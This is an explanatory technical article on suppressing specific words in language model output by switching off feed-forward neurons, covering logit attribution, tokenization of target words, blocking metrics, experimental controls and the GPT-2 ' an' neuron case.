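# Blocking chosen words in language model output by switching off neurons

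## How a neuron makes a word more likely

A language model writes text one piece at a time, computing at each step a probability for every piece that could come next. Researchers can trace part of that computation to individual units, called neurons, that raise the probability of a particular word. They can then set those neurons to zero or another uninformative value while the model writes. If the word stops appearing, they have blocked it without retraining the model or filtering its output. The method depends on knowing how much each neuron contributes to a word, which a short formula can initially estimate.

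### From text to the next token

A language model produces text in pieces called tokens. A token may be a whole word, part of a word, or a word together with the space before it. GPT-2, a 2019 model used in much of this research, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and one word usually corresponds to several of them. If the target word, meaning the word to keep out of the output, is "coffee", the vocabulary may include it with a leading space, without one, and with a capital letter, along with fragments that can spell "coffees". All the tokens that can begin or form the word are its target tokens, and an intervention that makes only one of them less likely leaves the other spellings available.

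The model first looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token of the prompt. In the smallest GPT-2, each vector has 768 entries. The vectors then pass through a stack of twelve layers, each with two parts. An attention block carries information from earlier token positions to the current one, and then a feed-forward block, also called an MLP, processes each position separately. Each block adds its output to the vector, so the vector at any position is a running sum of the initial vector and everything the layers have added so far. This sum is called the residual stream.

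After the last layer the model rescales the residual stream to a standard size and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary. A token's score, or logit, is the dot product of the final residual stream with that token's unembedding vector: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. The more the two vectors point the same way, the higher the logit. A function called softmax then converts logits to probabilities. With z for a logit,

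P(w) = exp(z_w) / (the sum of exp(z) over all tokens)

Finally, the program chooses the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draws one at random according to the probabilities (sampling). Under sampling, a token with probability 0.12 is chosen about one time in eight. The program adds the chosen token to the text and runs the computation again for the next one.

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 5 to every logit changes no probability, so a neuron makes a word more likely only if it raises that word's logit relative to the others.

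### What one neuron adds

The neurons sit in the feed-forward blocks, 3,072 to a block in the smallest GPT-2 and about 37,000 in the whole model. Each has two sets of weights, both fixed once training ends. The model takes the dot product of the first set with the incoming residual stream and passes the result through a nonlinear function, which gives the neuron's activation: a single number, different at each token position. The second set is the neuron's write vector, the direction it adds to the residual stream. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, wrote the whole block as a weighted sum of these directions. With m for an activation and v for a write vector, and leaving out constant bias terms,

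block output = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + m₃v₃ + …

Many newer models use gated blocks, as the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes. In these blocks, each neuron's activation is the product of two terms, but the output is still a sum of this form.

Since every block adds its output to the stream, and a logit is a dot product with the stream, one neuron's share of a logit separates cleanly from the rest. Writing u_w for the unembedding vector of token w,

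direct effect of neuron i on the logit of w = mᵢ × (vᵢ · u_w)

Geva and colleagues call the dot product the static score, because it is the same for every prompt and anyone with the weights can compute it. The activation, which depends on the text, is the dynamic coefficient. A neuron whose write vector strongly favours "coffee" does not raise "coffee" at a position where its activation is zero. Vocabulary projection computes the static score for every token in the vocabulary and sorts the results to list the words that a neuron would raise most.

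A neuron with a negative direct effect on a word makes that word less likely, so switching the neuron off makes the word more likely. The neuron's list of favoured words is not enough to determine the sign of the effect, because GPT-2's activation function allows negative values, and a negative activation reverses the list. Geva and colleagues found some neurons with negative activations among the largest contributors to a layer's output.

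Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3.0, and its write vector has a dot product of 0.8 with the unembedding vector for "coffee". The neuron adds 3.0 × 0.8 = 2.4 to the logit for "coffee". Suppose also that the neuron affects no other token, and that "coffee" has a probability of 0.60 with the neuron on. The odds of "coffee" are then 0.60 to 0.40, or 1.5. Switching the neuron off subtracts 2.4 from the logit, which divides the odds by e^2.4, or about 11. The odds fall to about 0.136, and the probability falls to about 0.12.

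Removing the same neuron has much less effect when the model is nearly certain. Dividing the odds by 11 lowers the probability of "coffee" only from 0.99 to 0.90. Contributions from several neurons add in the logits and therefore multiply in the odds, so removing a second neuron of equal strength would lower the probability from 0.12 to about 0.012. The assumption that the neuron leaves other tokens' logits unchanged is generous, since a real write vector has some dot product with every token in the vocabulary. If the neuron also added 2.4 to the logit of "tea", removing it would not change the odds of "coffee" against "tea".

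Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to or promote several unrelated things. Much recent work therefore uses SAE features instead. These are directions learned by a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to split activations into more interpretable parts. But the case for using plain neurons has become stronger. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of units that controls subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. They measured the gap between the logits of two forms of a verb, such as "is" and "are", which is closely related to what makes one word more likely than another. About a hundred neurons were enough to control this gap, and with a good selection method neurons did as well as SAE features. Earlier comparisons had favoured SAE features partly because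 they treated the entries of the block's output vector as the neurons. Using the activations inside the block instead made the sets of neurons needed about a hundred times smaller.

### What the formula leaves out

*ACE* (2025), a paper on editing the facts stored in models, presents the direct formula as a theorem, stating that each neuron's contribution to a logit is "strictly additive" and independent of the other neurons. This is true if the other activations stay fixed and the residual stream goes straight into the unembedding matrix, but neither condition quite holds in a working model.

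One departure from the illustration is layer normalisation, the rescaling step before unembedding, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its spread. The illustration still holds under the division alone, since its 0.8 can stand for the dot product after rescaling. But the neuron's output affects the spread, so removing the neuron changes the divisor and therefore every logit in the vocabulary.

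How much freezing the divisor matters depends on the component. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) compared the estimated direct effect of each attention head (one of the parallel units of an attention block) in GPT-2 Small when the divisor is frozen with its true direct effect when the divisor can change. The two differed by about 49 percent of the true effect on average. In a copy of the model that they had fine-tuned to run without normalisation, the difference was zero. The estimate is probably more accurate for single neurons than for heads. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) ran a similar comparison on 100 randomly chosen final-layer neurons, measuring the change in the model's prediction error, and found no significant difference between the frozen and the free divisor.

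The formula fails badly for a small group called "entropy neurons". Their write vectors are large but point in directions that the unembedding matrix maps to nearly zero, so they have almost no direct effect on any logit. Instead, they increase the divisor, which shrinks all the logits together and makes the model less confident. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) describes one in the last layer of GPT-2 Medium whose effect on the logits varied less from token to token than that of any other neuron in the model. Switching off such a neuron would sharpen the whole distribution and could make an already likely word even more likely, an effect that the neuron's vocabulary projection doesn't show.

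The larger omission is what later layers do with a neuron's output. A neuron in the last layer can affect the logits only through the final rescaling and the unembedding matrix. The output of any earlier neuron also feeds into the attention and feed-forward blocks above it, which may amplify it, cancel it, or use it for something unrelated to the words in its projection. The neuron's total effect on a word is its direct effect plus these indirect effects. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) warns that when a component works mainly through others, projecting it straight to the vocabulary shows a "side-effect". If a neuron matters because a later attention head picks up its output, the correct projection first passes the neuron's write vector through that head's weights. Some components matter only because they influence where a later head attends,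 so no list of promoted words can describe their role.

Some neurons in early layers affect the next token only through the indirect routes. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on a hundred web documents and identified the neuron in each layer that contributed most to each next token's logit. In the first layer, the top neuron was at an earlier position in the text more than half the time. A neuron at an earlier position can influence the current prediction only through attention, so the direct formula gives it a contribution of zero. Their attribution score keeps the activation but replaces the dot product with an estimate of how fast the logit changes as the activation changes, including effects through later layers.

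A neuron's direct effect can also differ from the effect of removing it. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) compared the two measures for whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter model answering factual prompts. The measures agreed well only in the late layers. In earlier layers, removal usually lowered the top answer's score less than the direct effect implied, because later layers compensated for part of the loss, which is called self-repair. The fall from 0.60 to 0.12 is therefore a reasonable forecast for a neuron near the end of the model but little more than a guess for one near the beginning.

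### Where the idea comes from

Switching off neurons in language systems, or ablation, is older than the models that now dominate the field. In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) studied LSTMs, an earlier type of network that reads text word by word and updates a hidden state at each step. By "neuron" they meant one entry of that hidden state, so their results do not transfer directly to feed-forward neurons. They ranked the entries by importance. Setting the top 50 to zero in a translation model lowered its score on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, by 15 to 20 points, while setting the bottom 50 to zero lowered it by half a point.

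Some of their neurons looked very specific. The ten words that most activated one of them were nine names of months and "presidential". A couple of neurons held the information about months, while information about nouns in general was spread over several dozen. This is encouraging for finding a small set of neurons to switch off, but these neurons were in the part of the model that reads the source sentence. A neuron that responds to "August" in the input doesn't necessarily cause the model to write it.

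In a companion study, *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018) set chosen neurons to values typical of a different grammatical property and checked the translation. Changing one neuron turned past tense into present in 67 percent of cases, and present into past in 49 percent. Grammatical number and gender were harder to change. The best success rates were 37 percent for number and 21 percent for gender, both with five neurons, and adding more neurons did not help.

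Geva and colleagues asked graduate students to look for patterns in the 30 top-scoring tokens of randomly sampled write vectors from feed-forward neurons. In GPT-2, the students could assign 37 percent of those tokens to a shared concept, such as drinks or relative pronouns, compared with 16 percent for random vectors. The typical write vector therefore promotes a loose group of related words, along with many tokens that fit no pattern. These groups often include several spellings of one word. One vector's top ten consisted almost entirely of "thank", "Thank", "THANK" and "thanks", some of them repeated because the list did not show leading spaces. The team also found that tokens reached first place mostly because a few neurons promoted them strongly, and saw little sign that neurons pushed down the tokens that lost first place. If words are chosen because neurons promote them, switching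 off those neurons is a reasonable way to try to block a word.

To reduce toxic language in GPT-2, the researchers instead fixed the activations of ten neurons at 3, a relatively high value. They had picked these neurons in under five minutes, choosing ones whose projections featured words like "safe", "thank" and "respectful". On 1,225 prompts known to provoke toxic text, the share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5 to 30.8 percent. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 21.7 to 25.3. The choice of neurons mattered a great deal. When the team sampled ten neurons from those an automatic toxicity grader had rated harmless, the share fell only to 52.7 percent.

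The method left on the neurons that promote toxic words and strengthened neurons that promote other words. Because softmax probabilities sum to one, this made the toxic words less likely. The result shows that a few neurons can change which words a model writes, but it is weak evidence that switching off the neurons that promote a word would remove that word from the output.

### Two reasons to block a word

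Researchers switch off neurons for two purposes, which Zhang and colleagues distinguish as locating and steering. The first is to test whether a neuron causes a word. A vocabulary projection shows only that the neuron could raise the probability of "coffee", so researchers ablate the neuron to test whether that probability depends on it in a given text. They measure how far the probability falls, and whether it falls further than when they ablate equally many randomly chosen neurons in the same layers. The second purpose is to control the output. For this, researchers measure the blocking rate, the share of prompts that used to produce the word and no longer do, and check the quality of the remaining text.

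If switching off a neuron lowers the probability of "coffee" from 0.60 to 0.12, that is strong evidence that the neuron promotes the word, but it is a poor way to block it. In a text with ten places where "coffee" has a probability of 0.12, a program that samples its tokens will still write the word at least once about 72 percent of the time. Switching off half the neurons in the model might bring that figure to zero by turning the text to gibberish, but it wouldn't show which neurons had produced the word.

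## Deciding what counts as blocked and measuring it

Before measuring a blocking rate, a researcher has to decide which strings count as the word. This decision determines which tokens' logits should fall and which strings to search for in the output.

### From a word to its tokens

A word can have up to six forms in a vocabulary: lower case, initial capital or all capitals, each with or without a leading space. Land and Meister (2026), in *Explicit Boundary Markers for Subword Vocabularies*, counted these forms in cl100k, an OpenAI vocabulary from 2022. Cl100k stores 3,784 of the 10,000 most frequent English words whole, in an average of 4.2 forms each, and 771 of them in all six. Each stored form is a separate token with its own unembedding vector, so a neuron that makes " coffee" more likely may have little effect on "Coffee".

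When the vocabulary lacks one of the forms, the model has to produce it from several tokens. In cl100k, "together" is a single token after a space, but without the space it becomes "to" and "gether". Land and Meister found 5,178 words with this kind of mismatch. *Attention is Case-Sensitive* (2026) shows that capitals can have the same effect in the tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens) of five models. Llama 3's tokenizer has one token for "running" but splits "RUNNING" into "RUN" and "NING", while Gemma 2's keeps both whole. A list of target tokens made for one model therefore can't be reused for another without checking.

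Inflected forms make the list longer. One swear word accounts for eight entries in a list of undesirable output tokens in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025). For *A Pseudo-Semantic Loss for Autoregressive Models with Logical Constraints* (2023), a research group at UCLA took a list of bad words, added a copy of each word with a leading space, and split everything into tokens, which gave 871 different "possibly-bad" tokens.

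The tokens are only possibly bad because many are also pieces of harmless words. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "catatonic", which a tokenizer may split into "cat" and "atonic". Banning the first piece bans every word that starts with it. Similarly, switching off the neurons that promote "cat" would also suppress talk of cats. Switching off those that promote "atonic" instead takes effect only after the model has written "cat", and may leave that fragment in the text. Short, common words that are single tokens are the easiest to block because they avoid this problem.

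A model can also produce a word from an unusual sequence of tokens. Pimentel and Meister (2024), in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*, point out that a tokenizer always splits "probability" the same way, say into " prob" and "ability", but that several other token sequences produce the same letters. Softmax gives each of them a probability above zero. Searching the finished text is therefore safer than searching the list of tokens when checking an output.

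### The probability of a whole word

The natural way to estimate the probability of a word that takes several tokens is to multiply the tokens' probabilities, each computed given the tokens before it. This is slightly wrong for GPT-style tokenizers, which mark where a word begins but not where it ends. If a tokenizer splits "coffeehouse" into " coffee" and "house", the probability of " coffee" includes the cases in which the model goes on to write "coffeehouse". *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound* (2024) proves that the probabilities of all possible next words, computed this way, can add up to more than one.

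Pimentel and Meister derive the correction:

P(word) = (product of the pieces' probabilities) × P(a new word starts after it) / P(a new word starts here)

Suppose the token " coffee" has a probability of 0.60, the model ends the word there 95 percent of the time, and there was a 98 percent chance that a new word was due. The corrected probability is 0.60 × 0.95 / 0.98, or about 0.58. The correction is small here, and much of it cancels in a before-and-after comparison. It would matter if an ablation turned "coffee" into "coffeehouse", because the probability of the token " coffee" might not change.

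It is important to add up the probabilities of all forms of a word, because suppressing one form can make the others more likely. If switching off a neuron lowers the probability of " coffee" from 0.60 to 0.12 and leaves the other logits unchanged, every other token becomes 2.2 times as likely, because together they now have 0.88 instead of 0.40. If "Coffee", " coffees" and the remaining forms had a combined probability of 0.05, they now have 0.11. The total for the word falls from 0.65 to 0.23, and almost half of what is left is in forms that a researcher tracking only " coffee" would miss.

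### The word, its family or the idea

A researcher may want to block the exact word ("coffee"), its word family ("coffees", "coffeehouse") or the idea, in which case "espresso" and "her usual morning brew" also count as failures. Results for one goal are weak evidence of how well a method meets the others.

A ban on an exact word is easy to evade in a language with many inflections. In *Negative Lexical Constraints in Neural Machine Translation*, Jon, Variš and colleagues (2023) gave English–Czech translation models words to avoid, usually in the dictionary form (lemma), and the models often produced the same word with a different ending. Training a model on stems (words with their endings cut off) instead of full forms helped, but many evasions remained. Counting lemmas catches these evasions, which an exact string match would record as successes. *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and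 colleagues, 2026) counts exact violations separately from words that share a stem or lemma with a forbidden word.

When blocking is done by switching off neurons, the word family is probably the most natural target. The write vectors that Geva and colleagues examined often promoted several spellings of a word together. Switching off a neuron with such a vector should affect all of those spellings, so it would be hard to block only one.

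Blocking an idea is a different task from blocking a word. In *Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling*, Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck (2024) gave Llama 3 8B toxic prompts and used an automatic grader to score the continuations. Over repeated attempts, the model produced something toxic at least once for 38.3 percent of the prompts. When they set the probability of every word on a list of bad words to zero, the figure fell only to 32.4 percent. Text can be toxic without swear words, just as a paragraph can be about coffee without using the word "coffee". A string search therefore can't measure whether an idea has been blocked. Researchers need human readers or a second model to judge the text, and the judge's errors affect the result.

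### Measuring at a fixed point in a text

The quickest way to measure blocking is to run the model twice on the same text, once with the neurons on and once with them off, and compare its predictions for the next token.

The *change in logit* is the word's score after the ablation minus its score before, which is −2.4 in the coffee illustration. It is the measure closest to a neuron's direct effect, so it is useful for comparing neurons. But only differences between logits affect the output, so the change in the difference between the logits of "coffee" and a strong competitor, such as "tea", is a better guide to the effect on the output.

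The *change in log-probability*, ln P(after) − ln P(before), takes all competing words into account, but it depends heavily on the word's initial probability. A logit drop of 2.4 changes the log-probability by −1.61 if the word starts at 0.60, by −0.10 at 0.99, and by −2.39 at 0.01. An average over many positions can therefore be large mostly because of positions where the model was already very unlikely to write the word.

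*Rank* is the word's place in the list of tokens sorted by probability. Greedy decoding always picks the token in first place. Whether "coffee" is still first at 0.12 depends on its strongest competitor. If that competitor had a probability of 0.05 before the ablation, it now has 0.11, and the program still writes "coffee". If it had 0.10, it now has 0.22, and the program writes it instead. Rank doesn't measure how close the probabilities are, so it is a poor guide to sampling, where a word in second place can still appear.

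None of these numbers shows what the model would write. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* (2024) steered a Llama 2 chat model towards short-term rewards by adding a vector to its activations, while the model's instructions told it to think long-term. The answer still favoured the long term, so the intervention seemed to have failed. Yet several of the top-ranked tokens now leaned towards the short term, where none had before, and the top two had almost equal probabilities, so a different random seed could have reversed the answer. Someone who read only the text would have missed this effect, though the probabilities alone might have led them to expect a different text.

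### Measuring in free generation

To find out whether the word is gone, researchers have to let the model write. The blocking rate compares outputs for the same prompts:

blocking rate = (prompts with the word before and without it after) / (prompts with the word before)

This measure is easy to interpret, but it counts an output with one "coffee" the same as one with nine. It also leaves out prompts that produce the word only after the ablation, so researchers should count those separately.

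When outputs are sampled, the blocking rate can overstate an intervention's effect, because the word may be missing from the second output by chance. Suppose that each prompt produces "coffee" in 60 percent of attempts. A researcher samples one output per prompt, keeps the prompts whose output contained the word, and runs them again without switching off any neurons. About 40 percent of the new outputs will lack the word, so an intervention that does nothing would have a blocking rate of about 40 percent. Researchers can estimate how much of the apparent blocking is chance by running the unaltered model a second time on the prompts they kept.

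Counting every appearance avoids the yes-or-no problem:

occurrences per thousand words = 1,000 × (appearances of the word) / (words generated)

Dividing the count by output length matters because an ablation can make outputs shorter. Even then, a few outputs that repeat the word many times can dominate the count. The count also doesn't distinguish a model that uses other words for the same meaning from one whose output no longer makes sense.

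Dividing this rate after the ablation by the rate before it allows common and rare words to be compared. A ratio of 1 means no effect and 0 means complete suppression. Paech and colleagues report the same information as a percentage reduction. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) instead take the ratio of the shares of outputs containing a word. After they altered chosen neurons, the share with "testing" fell from 13.86 to 0.19 percent, a ratio of about 0.014.

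A ratio doesn't show how common a word was before blocking. Paech and colleagues found that the name "Elara" was 85,513 times as frequent in the creative writing of Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, as in human text. A 90 percent reduction would still leave it about 8,500 times as frequent as in human text. The ratio is also unreliable for very rare words, because a fall from two appearances to one gives a ratio of 0.5 and could easily be chance.

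### Five chances to write the word

The measures can give very different impressions of the same ablation. Suppose that a text has five places where the model might write "coffee", each with a probability of 0.60, and that the outcomes are independent. The chance that the word appears at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.60)⁵ = 0.99

After the ablation lowers each probability to 0.12, the chance is

1 − (1 − 0.12)⁵ = 0.47

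| Measure | Before | After | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability at one opening | 0.60 | 0.12 | log-probability falls by 1.61 |
| Expected occurrences in the text | 3.0 | 0.6 | ratio of 0.20 |
| Chance of at least one occurrence | 99% | 47% | blocking rate of about 53% |

An 80 percent reduction in occurrences therefore leaves nearly half the texts containing the word. Switching off a second neuron with the same effect would lower the probability at each opening to about 0.012 and the chance of at least one appearance to about 6 percent. Longer texts need larger reductions, so a blocking rate is hard to interpret without the length of the outputs.

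Treating the openings as independent is a simplification. A model that has written "coffee" once may be more likely to write it again, in which case preventing the first appearance also prevents some of the later ones. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable word, so if "coffee" is still the most probable word at all five openings after falling to 0.12, the ablation doesn't block any of its appearances.

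Jon and colleagues measured the effect of a comparable reduction, although they changed the scores directly instead of switching off neurons. They forbade a translation model to reuse the content words of its own first translation, and subtracted a fixed penalty from the log-score of each forbidden word when the model was about to complete it. The model used beam search, which keeps several candidate translations and outputs the one with the best total score. With a penalty of 1, 62 percent of the forbidden words still appeared. A penalty of 2 left 46 percent and a penalty of 3 left 30 percent. The coffee neuron's reduction of 2.4 lies between the last two penalties, which suggests that switching off a single neuron of that strength would often fail to block a word.

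### Higher probability, same output

Intervening on neurons has also shifted a model's probabilities without changing its output. This happened in a related task, getting models to answer in the right language. *Can Language Neuron Intervention Reduce Non-Target Language Output?* (Xie, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested four models trained to follow instructions, three from the Llama family and the multilingual Bloomz. The models answered questions and summarised news articles in Japanese, Chinese, Spanish, French, Hindi and Indonesian, and each prompt named the language to use.

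The team first measured how well the average activation of each neuron, meaning a unit in any of the model's intermediate layers, separated texts in the target language from texts in other languages. They took the 1,000 highest-scoring and 1,000 lowest-scoring neurons and held each at its median value on target-language text while the model wrote. An automatic language identifier then checked the language of each response.

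Xie and colleagues report that the share of responses in the wrong language fell by only 0.83 percent on average. A plain average of the 48 changes they list, one for each combination of model, task and language, gives a fall of about 2.5 percentage points, which is still small. The individual results varied widely. When Bloomz answered questions in Japanese, wrong-language responses fell from 72 to 25 percent, but when it summarised news in Indonesian, they rose from 13 to 34 percent. Averages can also hide changes in both directions within a single setting. Among the Japanese answers of the smaller Llama 2 model, 20 percent switched to the correct language and 16 percent switched to a wrong one. The blocking rate counts only successes, so a measure like it would have made this result look much better than it was.

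To find out why so many responses stayed in the wrong language, the team examined the 20 most probable tokens at each step. As they had hoped, the intervention usually brought more target-language tokens into the top 20 or raised the highest-ranked one, but often none reached first place. The experiment used greedy decoding (temperature 0), which always picks the most probable token, so a rise from tenth place to second didn't change the text.

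Xie and colleagues were trying to make tokens more likely, whereas blocking a word means making it less likely. Switching off neurons can lower the probability of "coffee" substantially and still leave it the most likely token. Sampling would have shown some of the improvement in their experiment, but in a blocking experiment it can also produce the blocked word. An ablation can therefore fail completely under greedy decoding but partly succeed under sampling, or block the word completely under greedy decoding but only partly under sampling.

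### Designing a test

A good test uses prompts that normally make the model write the word. If the unaltered model writes "coffee" in only 3 percent of its outputs, finding that 97 percent of outputs lack the word after neurons are switched off doesn't show that the intervention worked. The prompts should also cover different kinds of text, because neurons that make "coffee" more likely in a breakfast scene may be inactive in a report on commodity prices.

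The researcher then splits the prompts into two sets, using one to find the neurons and choose how many to switch off, and the other to measure the result. Using the same prompts for both can overstate the effect, because some of the chosen neurons may matter only in those particular sentences. When Paech and colleagues tested ways of suppressing overused phrases, they likewise used 1,000 prompts kept out of training, collected 1,000 outputs for each condition, and reported 95 percent confidence intervals.

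Decoding settings, including temperature and maximum length, have to stay the same before and after switching off the neurons. Under sampling, one output is a poor estimate of how often a prompt produces the word, so several per prompt are better. But outputs from the same prompt resemble each other, so ten samples from each of 20 prompts are weaker evidence than one sample from each of 200. Confidence intervals should therefore reflect the number of prompts.

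The intervals are often wider than expected. If 106 of 200 prompts stop producing the word, the blocking rate is 53 percent, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 46 to 60. If none of 200 independent outputs contains "coffee", the true rate at which the word appears could still be as high as about 1.5 percent.

Finally, the test needs a control that switches off randomly chosen neurons, because switching off enough neurons will disturb any prediction. Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025) used such a control in a study of grammar, *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*. They looked for neurons in Llama 3 8B that contributed to predicting nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs. They ranked the neurons by one of the two terms that make up the activation in a gated block and selected 5,228, or 1.1 percent of all the feed-forward neurons. They then disabled these neurons and had the model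 predict the next word of unfinished sentences, 200 for each word class.

The predicted word changed class in 41.2 percent of cases on average. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen neurons in each layer changed its class in only 3.6 percent. The effect was largest for adjectives (59.2 percent, against 4.1 percent for random neurons) and smallest for nouns (22.3 percent, against 4.9 percent). The gap shows that the effect depended on which 5,228 neurons were disabled.

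The experiment does not show that the neurons are specific to grammar. The researchers chose them from those that contributed most to the model's predictions, while a random set will include many that were contributing little at the time. Disabling important neurons of any kind might disturb the next word more than disabling random ones. The researchers filtered out neurons that appeared equally often for all four classes, which makes this explanation less likely. But they disabled the neurons for all the classes together, so the experiment could not show whether the verb neurons affect verbs more than nouns.

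For a single word such as "coffee", a stricter control is to find the neurons for "tea" by the same method and switch those off instead. If "coffee" disappears just as often, the coffee neurons are probably for hot drinks or nouns in general, or are needed for the model to work at all.

One random set is also too few, since it may contain an important neuron by luck. Feng and colleagues reduced this risk by excluding the 50,000 neurons most strongly associated with the behaviour, then drawing random ones matched by number and layer. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) used five random draws, which gives some idea of how much the results vary. A researcher needs at least 19 random sets to show by ranking alone that the chosen neurons do better than chance at the usual 5 percent level, and every random set must block the word less often than the chosen neurons do.

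## Finding neurons by reading the model's weights

The least compute-intensive way to find neurons that promote a word is to search the model's weights without running it. The search computes each neuron's static score for the target word and sorts the neurons by that score. The static score is the part of a neuron's direct effect that doesn't depend on the text.

### The procedure

1. Take the unembedding vector of each target token, such as " coffee", "coffee" and " Coffee". The rescaling step before unembedding usually also multiplies each entry of the residual stream by a learned constant, so multiply the unembedding vectors by the same constants first.
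2. Compute the dot product of each of these vectors with the write vector of every neuron. For one token in the smallest GPT-2, this means about 37,000 dot products, which take a laptop a fraction of a second.
3. Subtract each neuron's average score across the vocabulary, because raising all logits equally changes no probability. A neuron that scores 0.8 for "coffee" and 0.5 for the average token favours "coffee" by only 0.3.
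4. Rank the neurons for each target token separately, by the size of the score and ignoring its sign.
5. For the neurons at the top of each ranking, compute the scores of all other tokens and read both ends of the list.

The last step indicates what else the model might lose along with the word. A neuron whose list consists of " coffee", "Coffee" and " coffees" is a good candidate for blocking the word family. If the list also includes "tea" and "latte", switching the neuron off will probably affect those words too. A list that mixes "coffee" with unrelated tokens suggests that the neuron is polysemantic, which makes the side effects of switching it off harder to predict.

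Every word has some neuron at the top of its ranking, so ranking first means little by itself. Even among 37,000 random draws from a bell curve, the highest would lie about four standard deviations above the average. A large gap between the first neuron and the rest is better evidence, and running the same search for a few unrelated words shows how large a gap is typical.

### Dot product or cosine similarity

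Cosine similarity is the dot product divided by the lengths of the two vectors, so it measures only how closely their directions match. Miller and Neo (2023), in *We Found An Neuron in GPT-2*, chose the dot product because it determines the effect on the logit. If two write vectors point the same way and one is 100 times longer, the longer one adds 100 times as much to the logit at the same activation.

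The activations may differ, however, as a reader of their post pointed out. Suppose a neuron uses ReLU, which turns negative inputs into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Doubling its input weights and halving its write vector doesn't change its output, but halves the write vector's dot product with every token. This is only roughly true for GPT-2's smoother activation function, but it is exactly true for a gated neuron, because one of the two terms that make up the activation is proportional to its weights. Training usually penalises large weights, which limits the imbalance between a neuron's input weights and its write vector, but a neuron with a short write vector may still have large activations.

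Cosine similarity removes this arbitrary scale, but it also removes real differences in strength. Multiplying the dot product by the neuron's typical activation removes the arbitrary scale and keeps those differences. In the illustration below, the unembedding vector for "coffee" has length 4.

| Neuron | Length of write vector | Cosine similarity | Dot product | Activation where "coffee" is likely | Added to the logit |
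|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B | 2.0 | 0.10 | 0.8 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.30 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |

Cosine similarity ranks A first and the dot product ranks C first, but only B has much effect on the output. Neuron C matches the word well but never fires where it could matter, so switching it off would achieve nothing. A neuron's overall firing rate can be misleading, because a neuron that is inactive in 99.9 percent of text could still be the most important one if the other 0.1 percent is about coffee. The weights don't show when a neuron fires, so a researcher has to run the model on text to find out.

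### The " an" neuron

An early search of this kind grew out of *We Discovered An Neuron*, a hackathon project by Joseph Miller and Clement Neo. They wanted to know how GPT-2 chooses between "a" and "an", since the right choice depends on a word the model has not yet written.

They struggled to find a prompt for which the smallest GPT-2 would predict " an" as the most likely next word, and switched to GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers and about 184,000 feed-forward neurons. Their final prompt described picking a pear from a pear tree and continued "I climbed up the apple tree and picked". The model gave " an" a probability of 64 percent. When they replaced "apple" with "lemon", the model predicted " a" instead.

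To find the parts of the model responsible, they used activation patching. They recorded the activations on the apple prompt, then ran the lemon prompt while substituting the recorded activations of one part at a time. With D for the logit of " an" minus the logit of " a", they measured

recovery = (D patched − D lemon) / (D apple − D lemon)

A recovery of 1 means the substitution restored the whole preference for " an", and 0 means it had no effect. Among the feed-forward blocks, layers 0 and 31 (counting from zero) stood out. Layer 0 was already known to matter for GPT-2's predictions in general, so they patched the neurons of layer 31 one by one. Patching neuron 892 alone recovered 50 percent of the difference, and patching the entire block recovered 49 percent, so the block's other neurons added no net recovery.

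The neuron's weights matched its apparent function. Its write vector had a much higher dot product with " an" than with comparison tokens such as " any" and " had". The few other tokens with unusually high scores included "An", " An" and "an". The neuron also had a much higher dot product with " an" than any other neuron in the model, although some others scored fairly high, so a search of the weights alone would have found it.

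Miller and Neo then ran the model on about 10 million tokens of varied text. The higher the neuron's activation, the more often " an" was the model's top prediction, and at the highest activations it always was. The model's top prediction was " an" only about 1,500 times, although the token occurred 12,000 times in the text. This helps explain why a good prompt was so hard to find.

This is good evidence that the neuron promotes " an", but weaker evidence that removing it would block the word. Patching added the neuron's activation to a prompt where it had been low, and this restored half of the preference for " an". Without the neuron, other parts of the model may still make " an" the most likely next word. The hackathon entry included a removal test, but Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher and one of the judges, pointed out that it reversed the sign of the activation instead of setting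 it to zero. He thought this was more likely to break something, because neurons of this type almost never have strongly negative activations. He recommended substituting an average or randomly chosen value.

### Other single-token neurons

Miller and Neo next searched for other neurons that might each be responsible for one token. They took the top neuron for every token and looked for those with the largest lead over the second-place neuron. They found a neuron in layer 28 for " though", but its activation was a poor guide to when the model predicted " though". The neuron also promoted " however", and the two words were competing to be the model's top prediction.

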